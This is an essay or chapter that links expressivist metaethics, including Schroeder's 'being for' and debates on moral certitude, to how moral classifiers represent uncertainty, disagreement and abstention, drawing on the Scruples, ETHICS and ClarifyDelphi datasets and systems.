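Thinking the lie a duty rules out the indifferent planner, but thinking it permitted does not. Without him, the two judgments would rule out exactly the same people. The table also separates indifference from indecision. An indifferent person has a complete plan, while a person with no view has not yet ruled out any plan.

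Dreier noted that expressivists may have to explain the distinction between indifference and indecision before they can use it. Schroeder's objection is more basic. In the table, disapproving of the lie rules out the indifferent planner, but there is no explanation of why it does, so the original clash between disapproval and tolerance remains unexplained. Gibbard also could not easily adopt the repair, because his argument that moral terms pick out natural properties requires hyperplanners who are never indifferent.

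Dreier's version still works for a designer who only wants to know which states to keep apart. The designer can use the table without settling what makes those states conflict.

### Being for

Schroeder reaches his own solution by asking why "green" causes no such problem. The attitude expressed by "grass is green" has two parts, belief and the property of being green, and the "not" in "Jon thinks that grass is not green" goes between them. If the sentence instead expressed a single, indivisible attitude towards grass, called believing-green, there would be no place for the "not".

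He divides disapproval in the same way, into a general attitude and a relation. The general attitude is being for something, a positive attitude that tends to lead people to do the thing they are for. The relation, in his example, is blaming someone for an action, though he says that avoiding the action would serve as well. "Telling the lie is wrong" then expresses being for blaming people for telling it. All four states now have a translation:

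- Jon thinks that telling the lie is wrong: he is for blaming people for telling it.
- Jon does not think that telling the lie is wrong: he is not for blaming people for telling it.
- Jon thinks that telling the lie is not wrong: he is for not blaming people for telling it.
- Jon thinks that not telling the lie is wrong: he is for blaming people for not telling it.

Disapproval and tolerance now conflict the way beliefs do, because blaming someone for the lie and not blaming them for it are incompatible. This assumes only that being for, like intention, is inconsistency-transmitting, meaning that it is inconsistent to hold the attitude toward two incompatible things.

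The same device handles "and", "or" and "if". Peter Geach challenged expressivists to explain why this argument is valid: lying is wrong; if lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong; so getting your little brother to lie is wrong. If A is blaming people for lying and B is blaming them for getting a little brother to lie, then the first premise expresses being for A, and the second expresses being for "B or not A". Anyone who denies the conclusion is for not B. A person who accepts the premises and denies the conclusion is inconsistent, because A, "B or not A" and not B cannot all hold.

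*Synopsis of Being For* (Schroeder, 2009) describes a major drawback of this solution. "The lie is wrong and grass is green" contradicts both "the lie is not wrong" and "grass is not green". To explain both contradictions in the same way, an expressivist must treat all three sentences as expressing being for, so ordinary beliefs must also be a form of being for. This is awkward because expressivism is usually motivated by a deep divide between beliefs and attitudes that move people to act.

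Mabrito (2009), in a review of *Being For*, the book in which Schroeder develops the theory, describes a problem with extending it to descriptive sentences. Schroeder first tries treating the belief that grass is green as being for proceeding as if grass is green. By his rule for negation, "grass is not green" should then express being for *not* proceeding as if grass is green. But a person can refuse to rely on grass being green without relying on its not being green. The theory distinguished having no view from holding the opposite view for moral sentences, but this attempt fails to do so for descriptive ones.

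Schroeder repairs this with a more complicated theory in which each sentence expresses a pair of attitudes. It copes with "and", "or", "all" and "some", but he finds no workable extension to tense, to words such as "might" and "must", or to "most". He concludes that expressivism is "an extremely unpromising hypothesis about the language that we actually speak". (He is not an expressivist, although in the synopsis he adds that the remaining problems are worth working on.)

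Several philosophers think that expressivists can answer the negation problem without Schroeder's single attitude. Mabrito suggests that attitudes have aims, and that two attitudes are inconsistent when their aims cannot both be achieved. If disapproving of stealing aims to bring about blame for it, and tolerating stealing aims not to, the two conflict without being forms of one attitude. *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem* (2021) starts with assent and dissent as basic attitudes, takes the conflict between them as primitive, and argues that this explains at least as much as Schroeder's single attitude does. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem for Expressivism* (2014) traces the difficulty to hidden quantifiers in words such as "forbidden" and "permitted". Roughly, "forbidden" might mean that an action is part of no acceptable course of conduct, and "permitted" that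 it is part of at least one.

These disputes don't put the distinction in doubt. Cognitivists also distinguish believing that the lie is not wrong from merely not believing that it is wrong. A moral classifier that confuses the two is therefore mistaken on either theory.

### From attitudes to classifier outputs

We can compare a classifier's outputs with Jon's states without assuming that the classifier has attitudes, because the comparison concerns only whether different states would produce different outputs.

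A classifier with the verdicts "wrong" and "acceptable" and no reject option resembles one of Gibbard's hyperplanners, since it has an answer for everything. It returns "acceptable" whenever it does not return "wrong", so it cannot fail to condemn an action without permitting it. With a confidence threshold of 0.8 it can, because it returns neither verdict when the probability of "wrong" is between 0.2 and 0.8.

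"Acceptable" still covers both duties and optional actions. Someone can tell them apart by asking the classifier separately about doing the action and about not doing it.

| Verdict on telling the lie | Verdict on not telling it | Combined meaning |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | acceptable | the lie is forbidden |
| acceptable | wrong | the lie is required |
| acceptable | acceptable | the lie is optional |
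| wrong | wrong | a dilemma: every choice is wrong |
| abstain | acceptable | the lie is not required; no verdict on whether it is permitted |
| abstain | abstain | no verdict on either |

Delphi's neutral class, "discretionary", belongs in the row where both verdicts are "acceptable". The row with a single abstention describes a common position. Many people are sure nobody has to tell a comforting lie, but have no view on whether telling one is wrong. A classifier that labels only the lie itself cannot represent that position.

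In Schroeder's terms, a person with no view on the lie is neither for blaming people for it nor for not blaming them. It is not obvious how to represent the absence of both attitudes with probabilities. If the probability of "wrong" is p, the probability of "not wrong" is 1 − p, so lowering one always raises the other.

Suppose two people consider whether a comforting lie is wrong. Ana has weighed honesty against kindness, believes one answer is right, and gives the two answers even odds. Ben has no view and declines to give any odds. A classifier could represent each person only by returning 0.5 for both answers.

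Having no view differs from giving every verdict equal probability, because those probabilities depend on how the developer drew up the list of verdicts. If the list is "wrong" and "acceptable", each gets a half. If the developer splits "acceptable" into "discretionary" and "good", "wrong" gets a third, and the total for permitted actions rises to two thirds. Ben, who has no view, is no closer to permitting the lie after the split. Ana has reasons for giving "wrong" a half, so she would keep that half and divide the other between the two new verdicts.

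To represent Ben, a system needs a quantity it can withhold from every verdict. One simple design divides a total of 1 among support for "wrong", support for "not wrong" and an uncommitted remainder. The figures below are invented. The last column shows the probability of "wrong" when the remainder is split equally between the two verdicts.

| State | Support for "wrong" | Support for "not wrong" | Uncommitted | Ordinary probability of "wrong" |
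|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks it wrong | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.925 |
| Thinks it not wrong | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Unsure which view is right | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| No view | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The last two rows differ in three columns but have the same value in the one that a standard classifier outputs. A classifier that abstains based on a threshold in that column will therefore abstain on both.

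It is harder to say how a system could learn the uncommitted share. Adding "no view" to the list of labels and training on people's choices would not be enough. The model would then estimate the chance that a person picks "no view", and it might assign a 95% probability to most people picking it. That confident prediction about people would leave open whether the model has a view of its own. Whether a trained option of this kind could ever amount to suspended judgment is a further question. Measuring how unfamiliar the input is would not be enough either, because a philosopher who has studied lying for thirty years may know every argument about the comforting lie and still have no view on it.

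### Certainty and importance

Uncertainty about which view is right raises a separate problem for expressivists. Smith (2002), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, argues that they cannot accommodate this uncertainty. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, lists the three features of a moral judgment that Smith distinguishes. Certitude is how confident the person is. Robustness is how stable that confidence would be given new information. Importance is how much the person thinks is at stake.

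Certitude, importance and robustness vary separately. Jon may be certain that the comforting lie is wrong but consider it trivial. He may be only half sure that eating meat is wrong, but think that if it is wrong, it is very wrong. Cognitivists can describe this easily. Importance is part of what Jon believes, certitude is his degree of belief, and robustness is how stable that degree is.

An attitude such as disapproval varies only in strength and stability. If its strength represents importance and its stability represents robustness, no feature is left to represent certitude. Strength cannot represent both importance and certitude, because Jon's judgments about the lie and about meat might then both be moderate disapproval. Yet an argument that removed all his doubts should sharply increase his disapproval of eating meat and leave his disapproval of the lie unchanged.

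Lenman replied on behalf of the expressivists. Ridge (2003) did so independently in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*. Ridge later defended a hybrid theory, in which a moral judgment combines an attitude with a belief. In a simple version, Jon disapproves of betraying trust and believes, with some confidence, that the comforting lie betrays trust. The judgment's certitude comes from his confidence in that belief, and its importance comes from the strength of his disapproval.

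In *Expressivism and moral certitude*, Bykvist and Olson (2009) attacked Ridge's hybrid. The hardest cases concern what they call fundamental moral certitude. Jon may know that the lie betrays trust but be unsure whether betraying trust is wrong. In the simple version, there is no belief left for Jon to be unsure about. In *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude*, Bykvist and Olson (2017) rejected two further proposals that Eriksson and Francén Olinder made in 2016.

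Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, draws on Schroeder's notion of being for. On this account, disapproval has two parts that can each come in degrees: how strongly Jon is for blaming, and how much blame he is for. He is strongly for mild blame for the lie and weakly for severe blame for eating meat. Sepielli argues that any expressivist theory with a chance of solving Geach's problem can also answer Smith. If he is right, the two-part structure that lets expressivists account for permission also lets them account for moral uncertainty.

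Bykvist and Olson, in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, reply that the proposal shares many of the faults of earlier ones and adds some of its own. One question is what scale the proposal should use. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, in *Metaethical Implications*, note that the leading non-cognitivists want to allow that a person can be completely certain that an action is right, and can be less certain of a moral claim than of a non-moral one. Degrees of belief allow both because they run from zero to one. Strength of being for has no obvious maximum, so it is unclear what full certainty would be.

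Mabrito points to a related problem with "or". Suppose Jon is sure that stealing or murder is wrong but cannot decide which. On Schroeder's semantics, Jon is for blaming people for stealing or blaming them for murder. That sounds as if he does not mind which of the two gets blamed, but he does. The semantics represents his indecision as indifference, which is the confusion Dreier set out to prevent.

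Later replies divide over whether moral doubt is the same kind of state as ordinary doubt. Bob Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists* (2020), treats "lying is wrong, but I might be mistaken" as an expression of moral uncertainty, which adds to the need for an account of that uncertainty. Ridge argued in the same year that confidence in a moral claim is the same kind of state as confidence in a descriptive one. By contrast, Makins, in *Attitudinal Ambivalence* (2021), argues that moral doubt is ambivalence, a conflict between a person's attitudes, and differs fundamentally from an uncertain belief. Bykvist, Björkholm and Olson, in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* (2020), still call degrees of moral certainty a difficult challenge for expressivists, and no reply has won general acceptance.

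If Makins is right, ambivalence is a third possible meaning of a flat distribution. An ambivalent person is strongly drawn both to condemn the lie and to approve of it. A system that divides a fixed total between the verdicts cannot represent this, because strong support for one leaves little for the other. It would need a separate score for each verdict, so that both could be high at once.

Classifiers have the reverse of Smith's problem, since their output represents certainty but not importance. A classifier that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7 for both a white lie and withholding a diagnosis from a patient will abstain on both at a threshold of 0.8, even though a mistake about the diagnosis could do far more harm. A developer could set different penalties for the two, but someone would first have to specify that one matters more.

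### What a low-confidence output is uncertain about

A realist and an expressivist can agree that the classifier's 0.7 for the comforting lie is an estimate about the reference label, but they disagree about what other uncertainty the output could represent.

A realist thinks there is a fact about whether the lie is wrong. The classifier's output is evidence about that fact only if the people who supplied the labels tend to judge such matters correctly. If they do, an output of 0.7 is some evidence that the lie is wrong, and the missing 0.3 reflects how far that evidence is from conclusive. If they do not, even a near-certain prediction of the label may be no evidence about the lie. The realist can therefore ask how well the labels match the moral facts as well as how well the classifier matches the labels, and calibration measures only the second.

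For an expressivist, the labels record attitudes that people voiced, and the classifier predicts whether a given labeller would disapprove. This prediction is descriptive, like a forecast of how someone will vote. Moral uncertainty is a different state, perhaps weakly being for blame or being ambivalent. An expressivist would not find either in a bare prediction, however low its confidence. A system that acts on its outputs, for example by blocking the actions it classes as wrong, might come closer, because being for something involves a tendency to do it. A filter that blocked actions only weakly, or blocked some lies and let similar ones through, would be a better candidate for moral indecision than a probability of 0.7.

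Realists and expressivists also interpret disagreement among the labellers differently. If 70% condemned the lie and 30% accepted it, a realist will say that one group is mistaken about the lie, provided they all had the same lie in mind. An expressivist sees a clash of attitudes. She may still say that one group is mistaken, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that many expressivists regard that remark as a further moral judgment, which expresses the speaker's own attitude to the lie.

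## Scruples: moral labels when the annotators disagree

If 70% of people condemn a comforting lie and 30% accept it, many datasets record only "wrong". *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) introduced a dataset of the same name that keeps the split. It contains 32,766 personal stories from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or are thinking of doing, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users reply with one of five verdicts, and the dataset records how many chose each. In one story, the writer shut the door on a salesman before he could speak, and all seven voters blamed the salesman.

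In a sample of 2,500 stories, 54.4% of the votes were against the other person, 29.8% against the author and 4.8% against everybody. 8.9% were for "nobody is wrong", which means the conduct was permissible, much like Delphi's discretionary class. The other 2.1% were requests for more information. These requests are the closest the forum comes to abstention, but they probably understate how often people withhold judgment, because a reader who reaches no view has no label to pick and can move on without voting.

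A second part of Scruples contains 10,000 pairs of short actions, called dilemmas. At least five paid annotators judged which action in each pair was less ethical. One pair consists of telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five annotators judged the first action less ethical. The actions are paired at random, and Lourie and colleagues note that often neither is clearly worse. An even vote may therefore mean only that people saw no difference.

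The best model in 2020 was RoBERTa, a language model that the team trained further on the votes. They scored it from 0 to 1, giving rare labels the same weight as common ones. It scored 0.305 on the stories, where people scored 0.490, and 0.783 on the dilemmas, where people scored 0.804. Lourie and colleagues suggest that following a long story was harder for these models than making basic moral judgments.

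Language models have improved greatly since then, but they can still misjudge how people divide. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,618 newer stories from the same forum and asked ten language models for as many verdicts on each story as people had given. The GPT models came closest, but their share of "acceptable" verdicts still differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. On stories that split people almost evenly, the gap was about 34 points, compared with about 50 for a model that always gave the same verdict. Even the best models often repeated one verdict on these stories, usually "acceptable". A system that treated this repetition as confidence would answer many of the questions on which people disagree most.

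### The best achievable score

Some of a model's error on Scruples is unavoidable, because nobody can predict every vote on a story that divides people. Lourie and colleagues score predictions by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the label a voter chose, so lower scores are better. If a community splits evenly between two labels, the best possible forecast gives each a probability of 0.5 and scores 0.69. The best possible score is 0.33 for a 90–10 split and reaches 0 only when the community is unanimous.

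The team therefore compares models with an imaginary oracle that knows what share of the community supports each label, but not which votes people will cast. The true shares are unknown, however, and the median story has only eight votes. Even seven votes out of seven against the salesman do not show that everyone blames him. If 85% of the community did, all seven votes would still go against him about a third of the time.

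To estimate the oracle's score, Lourie and colleagues first fit a distribution of the shares across stories. They combine it with each story's votes to get a range of plausible shares for that story. They then draw shares at random from that range, score them as if they were the oracle's forecast, and average the scores over thousands of repetitions. In simulations where they knew the true score, the estimate was off by at most 3.1%, even with three votes per example.

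On the stories, the lowest achievable cross-entropy is estimated at 0.742. The best model scored 1.030, and giving all five labels equal probability scores 1.609. About 70% of the best model's loss would remain even if it perfectly predicted how the community divides on each story. On the dilemmas, the estimated lowest score is 0.498, and the best model scored 0.566. These estimates assume that people vote independently. Forum users can read earlier comments before they vote, which may make the community look more united than it is and the estimates lower than they should be.

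### Divided opinion and a model's ignorance

An ordinary classifier that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.5 might be certain that half the community would choose that label. It might also have no idea what the community thinks. Lourie and colleagues separate the two by having the model output a whole distribution over the possible shares. With two labels, let p be the share of people who would say "wrong". The model outputs two positive numbers, a and b, and the probability density of p is proportional to

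p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1).

This is the two-label case of the Dirichlet distribution. Its average is a / (a + b), and it concentrates more tightly around that average as a + b grows. The values a and b behave roughly like counts of votes already observed.

| Parameters (a, b) | Average share saying "wrong" | Range holding 95% of the probability | Chance that the next ten votes are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
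| (50, 50) | 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.3% |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.025 to 0.975 | 18% |

With (50, 50), the model predicts an evenly split community, while with (1, 1), every split is equally likely, including near-unanimity in either direction. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so Chow's rule, applied to the average with a threshold of 0.8, makes the classifier abstain on both.

This is no mistake when predicting a single vote, since the next voter is equally likely to go either way in both cases. But the two cases should be handled differently after the abstention, because more votes can make up for a lack of data about the community but can't remove a division within it. Suppose ten more people vote and all say "wrong". Adding their votes to (1, 1) gives (11, 1), with an average of 0.92, and the classifier can now answer. Adding them to (50, 50) gives (60, 50), with an average of only 0.55.

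A model can learn the difference because the two distributions predict different patterns of votes. With ten voters, (50, 50) gives a five–five result a 23% chance and ten votes for "wrong" a 0.15% chance. Under (1, 1), each of these has a chance of one in eleven. If stories that look alike to the model always produce close votes, training favours large parameters. If they produce landslides in both directions, training favours small ones. For a story with N votes, of which Y_j went to label j, the loss is, apart from terms the model cannot affect,

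−log [ Γ(A) / Γ(N + A) × Π Γ(Y_j + α_j) / Γ(α_j) ],

where α_j is the model's parameter for label j, A is their total, the product runs over the labels, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

The evidence that this works is weak. The new output layer improved RoBERTa's cross-entropy from 1.046 to 1.030 on the stories and from 0.577 to 0.566 on the dilemmas. But RoBERTa did equally well on both tasks when the team gave it an ordinary output layer and trained it on the vote shares instead of the majority label, so the gain probably comes from using all the votes. Cross-entropy also depends only on the average of the distribution, so it cannot show whether the total a + b is small on stories the model handles poorly. The loss doesn't force a small total on unfamiliar inputs either, so switching off a dead friend's digital copy could still get a confident (5,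 95).

Even a perfect version would describe only what the model knows about other people's opinions, so an output of (1, 1) for the comforting lie does not by itself mean that the model is withholding judgment about the lie.

### ETHICS and the removal of disagreement

ETHICS, one of the datasets behind Delphi, contains more than 130,000 examples chosen because people agree on them. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, wanted to test whether models can predict widely shared moral judgments, and contested examples don't suit that test. For the part on everyday morality, paid workers wrote short scenarios, avoiding topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Five other workers relabelled each scenario, and the team kept it if at least four agreed. The team also took longer scenarios from the same forum as Scruples, but kept only those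 with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

A model learns intermediate probabilities from groups of similar cases with mixed labels, and this filtering removes most of those groups. In the remaining data, similar cases nearly always have the same label, so training pushes every probability towards 0 or 1. The model has few morally ambiguous examples from which to learn when 0.5 is the right output. It may still output 0.5, but this low confidence most likely means that it cannot tell which label a clear case should have.

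One of Hendrycks and colleagues' examples fits this explanation. A small model trained on ETHICS gave a 55% probability that advising a woman named Lauren to have her ovaries sterilized "to improve the gene pool" was clearly wrong. When they changed her name to Ruth, the probability fell to 46%. These probabilities are unlikely to reflect public disagreement about the advice.

The filter for short scenarios is also weaker than it looks, because five people drawn at random from an evenly divided population will agree by at least four to one 37.5% of the time. Some divisive scenarios may therefore have passed the filter, and these are labeled as clear in the dataset given to the model.

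To test whether their models could recognise disagreement, Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 more forum stories on which the vote was between 40% and 60%. They then measured how often a model was less confident about a randomly chosen contentious story than about a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing would score 50%. RoBERTa scored 69%, and two other models scored 58% and 56%. RoBERTa had given the right verdict 90.4% of the time on the ordinary test of everyday morality, so high accuracy on clear cases did not ensure that a model could pick out the unclear ones.

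Recent models do better on the verdicts themselves. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected new human judgments and reasons for 500 items derived from ETHICS, and found that current models often match the majority's label. But the models weighed considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping differently than people did. Two judges who weigh these differently can agree on every easy case and still disagree on the hard ones, which ETHICS leaves out.

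### What moral confidence is calibrated to

Calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, so it depends on what counts as right. A moral classifier's label could be judged against at least three standards: the next annotator's vote, the majority view, or the moral truth. If exactly 70% of people condemn a comforting lie, the ideal confidence in "wrong" is 0.7 for predicting the next vote and 1 for predicting the majority view. The 70% figure doesn't determine how confident the classifier should be that the lie is in fact wrong.

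*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that when calibration is measured against the majority label, as is usual, a model can score badly even if it matches the human votes exactly. The paper tests an oracle whose probability for each label is the share of people who chose it. The oracle's top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is lower wherever people disagree, and the standard measure counts that gap as calibration error. On a set of language questions with 100 votes each, the oracle's error was 0.25, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary RoBERTa model. Adjusting RoBERTa's confidences after training cut its calibration error to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Baan and colleagues propose measuring that distance instead.

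The choice of target can determine whether a classifier abstains. Both distributions in the table have an average of 0.6, but the first is based on far more evidence.

| Parameters (a, b) | Chance that the next voter says "wrong" | Chance that most people say "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| (60, 40) | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| (3, 2) | 0.60 | 0.69 |

With a threshold of 0.8, a classifier calibrated to the next vote abstains on both. One calibrated to the majority abstains on the second but answers "wrong" on the first with 98% confidence, although about 40% of people disagree.

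The next vote is the easiest target to defend as a measurement, because anyone can check it by asking another person and it preserves the split. Estimating it requires many votes. With eight votes from an evenly divided community, the observed share typically misses the true share by 18 percentage points. A system with this target will also abstain on every question that divides people, even if it predicts the split accurately.

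Using the majority label suits a system that has to act, such as a filter that must block a message or let it through. Voting also corrects for carelessness. If each annotator is right more often than not and they err independently, the majority is right more often than any one of them. That argument works well for misread stories but fails for a prejudice the annotators share, because their errors are then not independent.

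Most people who ask whether they were wrong want to know the moral truth. People who posted their stories on Reddit could read the votes themselves, and many presumably hoped to learn something about what they had done. Moral truth is also the only target by which a unanimous community can be mistaken. But nobody has a set of labels known to be the moral truth.

In a 2025 article on the metaethics of benchmarks, LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. A benchmark compares outputs with correct answers, so one for ethics assumes that moral questions have objective answers and that researchers know them. Moral philosophers dispute the first assumption. LaCroix and Luccioni mention Scruples among the projects that use moral dilemmas as benchmarks, and add that philosophers design such dilemmas to have no right answer. They write that a company that advertises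 a model as more ethical because of its score misleads the public about what the score measures.

This objection is strong against the third target and much weaker against the other two. How people voted is a fact whether or not realism is true, and LaCroix and Luccioni allow that there may be facts about social conventions. Lourie and colleagues say that they are predicting a community's judgments. The problem arises when other researchers use such labels as correct answers. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues surveyed 45 datasets and found that many treat human judgment as moral truth by scoring models on "accuracy", where they prefer the word "agreement". Most of the datasets also derive from ETHICS, Scruples or Social Chemistry, so apparently new work repeats the same assumption and reuses the same people's votes.

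Another possible target is how far different moral theories agree, which Clausen and colleagues call theoretical moral certainty. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on well-being, may approve of the comforting lie, while someone who follows a strict rule against lying will condemn it, so a model should be unsure. Measuring this agreement doesn't require polling the public, but someone has to choose the theories and decide how much each one counts, and that choice is itself a moral judgment.

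### Uneven abstention and hidden dissent

Abstaining on low-confidence inputs usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average, but the benefit may be uneven across groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. None contains moral verdicts, though one consists of online comments labelled for toxicity. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more. On a task about how pairs of sentences relate, cutting coverage to 50% raised accuracy in the worst group from 65% to 75%, and in the next worst from 77% to 95%. On photographs classified by hair colour, abstaining more lowered the worst group's accuracy.

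Abstention can lower accuracy on a group of questions if the classifier tends to be more confident when it is wrong. Suppose a moral classifier is right on 40 of 100 questions about duties to relatives, and a confidence threshold keeps 20 of the right verdicts and 45 of the wrong ones. Accuracy on these questions falls from 40% to 31%, even if it rises everywhere else. Jones and colleagues prove that, when the confidences follow a common bell-like pattern, a higher threshold improves accuracy in any group where the model was right more than half the time and worsens it where the model was right less than half the time.

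In the datasets Jones and colleagues used, the confident errors came from misleading cues. A model that detects fluid around the lungs partly by looking for a chest tube, which is used to treat it, will miss untreated patients. Delphi's approval of genocide "if it creates jobs" suggests that moral classifiers learn such cues too. Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to do as well as possible on the group where they performed worst. Abstention then helped every group, but this training method requires group labels.

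Those results concern groups of inputs with known labels. When the labels are people's moral opinions, the annotators also form groups, and a confident majority can hide a minority's dissent even if the classifier predicts the votes perfectly. In an invented community, one group makes up 90% of the voters and another 10%. The classifier predicts every vote share exactly and has a threshold of 0.8.

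| Action | Larger group: "wrong" | Smaller group: "wrong" | All voters: "wrong" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a parent into a care home | 10% | 90% | 18% | acceptable |
| Missing an uncle's funeral | 5% | 50% | 9.5% | acceptable |
| Cutting off a brother who drinks | 50% | 90% | 54% | abstain |

The classifier calls the care home acceptable with 82% confidence, and 82% of voters agree, so it is perfectly calibrated. Yet nine in ten members of the smaller group think the verdict is wrong. The classifier also answers on the funeral, where the smaller group is evenly divided. It abstains only on the brother, where the larger group is divided and the smaller one has a clear view. In this community, its abstentions depend on whether the larger group is divided. A Dirichlet output would not change that, since parameters of (18, 82) describe the care home vote with confidence and lead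 to the same verdict.

The filter in ETHICS can hide dissent in the same way before training begins. A forum story with 95% agreement passes, although the other 5% may include every voter from some religious or national minority. Reporting the share of votes instead of only the verdict would at least show that some people disagree. Finding out who they are requires information about the voters, and Clausen and colleagues note that ETHICS has none about its annotators. They also describe Reddit's users as mostly young men in North America, so on many questions the people who would disagree may never have voted.

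## ClarifyDelphi: asking for a missing fact instead of abstaining

Readers of the Reddit forum behind Scruples can reply that they need more information. Researchers have given the same option to people choosing between kidney patients. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports that these requests make up 4.49% of the labelled comments in a larger collection from the forum, and excludes them because the commenter has not selected a verdict. But a request for information is more useful than no answer, because it identifies a fact the verdict depends on.

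*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that asks the user for missing facts. The short descriptions that Delphi judges often leave out facts that affect the verdict. For example, offering someone a cup of coffee is polite if they are a colleague but irresponsible if they are a toddler. ClarifyDelphi replies to a description with Delphi's verdict and a question, such as "Who did you offer it to?" The user answers, and Delphi judges the fuller description.

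ClarifyDelphi gives a default verdict and asks a question for every input, so it does not abstain. A developer who wanted it to ask instead of abstaining would have to add a rule for withholding the default verdict.

### How the system learns what to ask

A question is good if its answer could change the verdict. The answer to "When did you offer it?" usually couldn't. Pyatkin and colleagues call an answer that counts against the default verdict a weakener and one that supports it a strengthener.

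They first trained a question generator, a version of T5 with 770 million parameters, to imitate people. The team showed each of 6,425 situations to five annotators, drawn from a pool of 145 paid workers, and each annotator wrote a question about it. More than one annotator wrote exactly the same question for only 10% of the situations, so there is rarely one obvious thing to ask. The team also trained an answer generator, which takes a situation and a question and writes a weakener or a strengthener on request. Reinforcement learning then improved the questions in a loop:

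1. The question generator writes a question about a situation.
2. The answer generator writes a weakener and a strengthener. A filter discards answers that contradict the situation or add nothing to it.
3. Another model merges the situation with each answer, giving for instance "offering a cup of coffee to a toddler".
4. Delphi assigns each merged description probabilities for "bad", "ok" and "good".
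5. The question earns a reward equal to the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and training makes high-scoring questions more likely.

The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, limits how far each step can change the generator. Training also penalizes the generator for drifting far from the version trained to imitate people. Nobody rates questions during this stage.

The measure in step 5 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are Delphi's probabilities under the two answers and M is their average, then

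JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)], where H(P) = −Σ p log₂ p.

H is entropy, which is zero when one verdict is certain and highest when all verdicts are equally likely. The divergence is 0 if the answer makes no difference and 1 if it turns certainty in one verdict into certainty in another.

This reward doesn't account for how likely each answer is. Answering yes to "Did someone threaten to kill you?" would excuse almost any wrongful act, so the question could score highly even though the answer is nearly always no. The reward also treats the three classes alike, so an answer that moves an action from "ok" to "good" can count as much as one that moves it from "ok" to "bad", though only the second changes whether the action is permitted.

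### How good the questions are

Pyatkin and colleagues had annotators rate questions for 500 new situations. After removing irrelevant and uninformative questions, they asked annotators to judge each situation as generally ok or not. The annotators then said whether they could think of an answer to a question that would change their mind, and one that would make them more certain.

| Method | Could change their mind | Could make them more certain | Both |
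|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Always asking a "why" question | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Picking the candidate with the highest divergence | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Question generator without reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

Reinforcement learning added ten percentage points to the last column, but always asking "why" did nearly as well. The third method, which generates many questions and picks the one whose answers move Delphi the most, is a useful check on the reward. Its simulated answers flipped Delphi's verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi, yet people found its questions less consequential. Pyatkin and colleagues take this as a sign that Delphi's probabilities are not always well calibrated.

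Some of the published questions are weak. For "stealing money from your parents", the system asks "How did you steal the money?" and, after the answer that it came from their wallet, "How much money did you steal?" The team limits conversations to three turns because after that the merged descriptions start to deteriorate and the questions become repetitive.

### Conditional verdicts

Suppose a classifier with two verdicts gives each of the following actions a 0.5 probability of being "wrong", and gives both answers to the question equal probability. The figures are invented.

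| Action | Question | "Wrong" if yes | "Wrong" if no | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a letter addressed to my mother | Did she ask you to? | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Arriving an hour late for a friend's dinner | Did you call ahead? | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Praising an ugly scarf that a friend knitted | Did she ask what you thought? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier abstains on all three cases. Its score of 0.5 for the letter is the average of two firm verdicts, and it needs only a fact about the mother to choose between them. But the description of the scarf case already includes the relevant facts, and the people who labeled it are evenly split on whether white lies are objectionable.

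Chow's rule gives the value of each question. If the penalty is 0.2 for abstaining and 1 for an error, answering the letter case once the mother's wishes are known has an expected penalty of 0.05, which is 0.15 less than abstaining. The question is worth asking if the penalty for asking is less than that difference. For the late guest, the answer determines which verdict is most likely, but confidence only reaches 0.7, so the classifier still abstains and asking gains nothing. ClarifyDelphi's reward would still give that question some credit.

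The classifier has no hidden verdict on the letter as described. At exactly 0.5, neither verdict leads, and a forced answer would depend on how the programmer breaks ties. At 0.52, "wrong" would lead, but only because of a guess about how often mothers ask their children to open letters. The classifier has a firm verdict for each way the facts might be, so it isn't withholding judgment either. A person in the same position would say "it depends on whether she asked", and would not be undecided about the ethics of opening letters. Expressivists find this kind of moral uncertainty easy to explain, because the doubt is about a fact rather than a principle.

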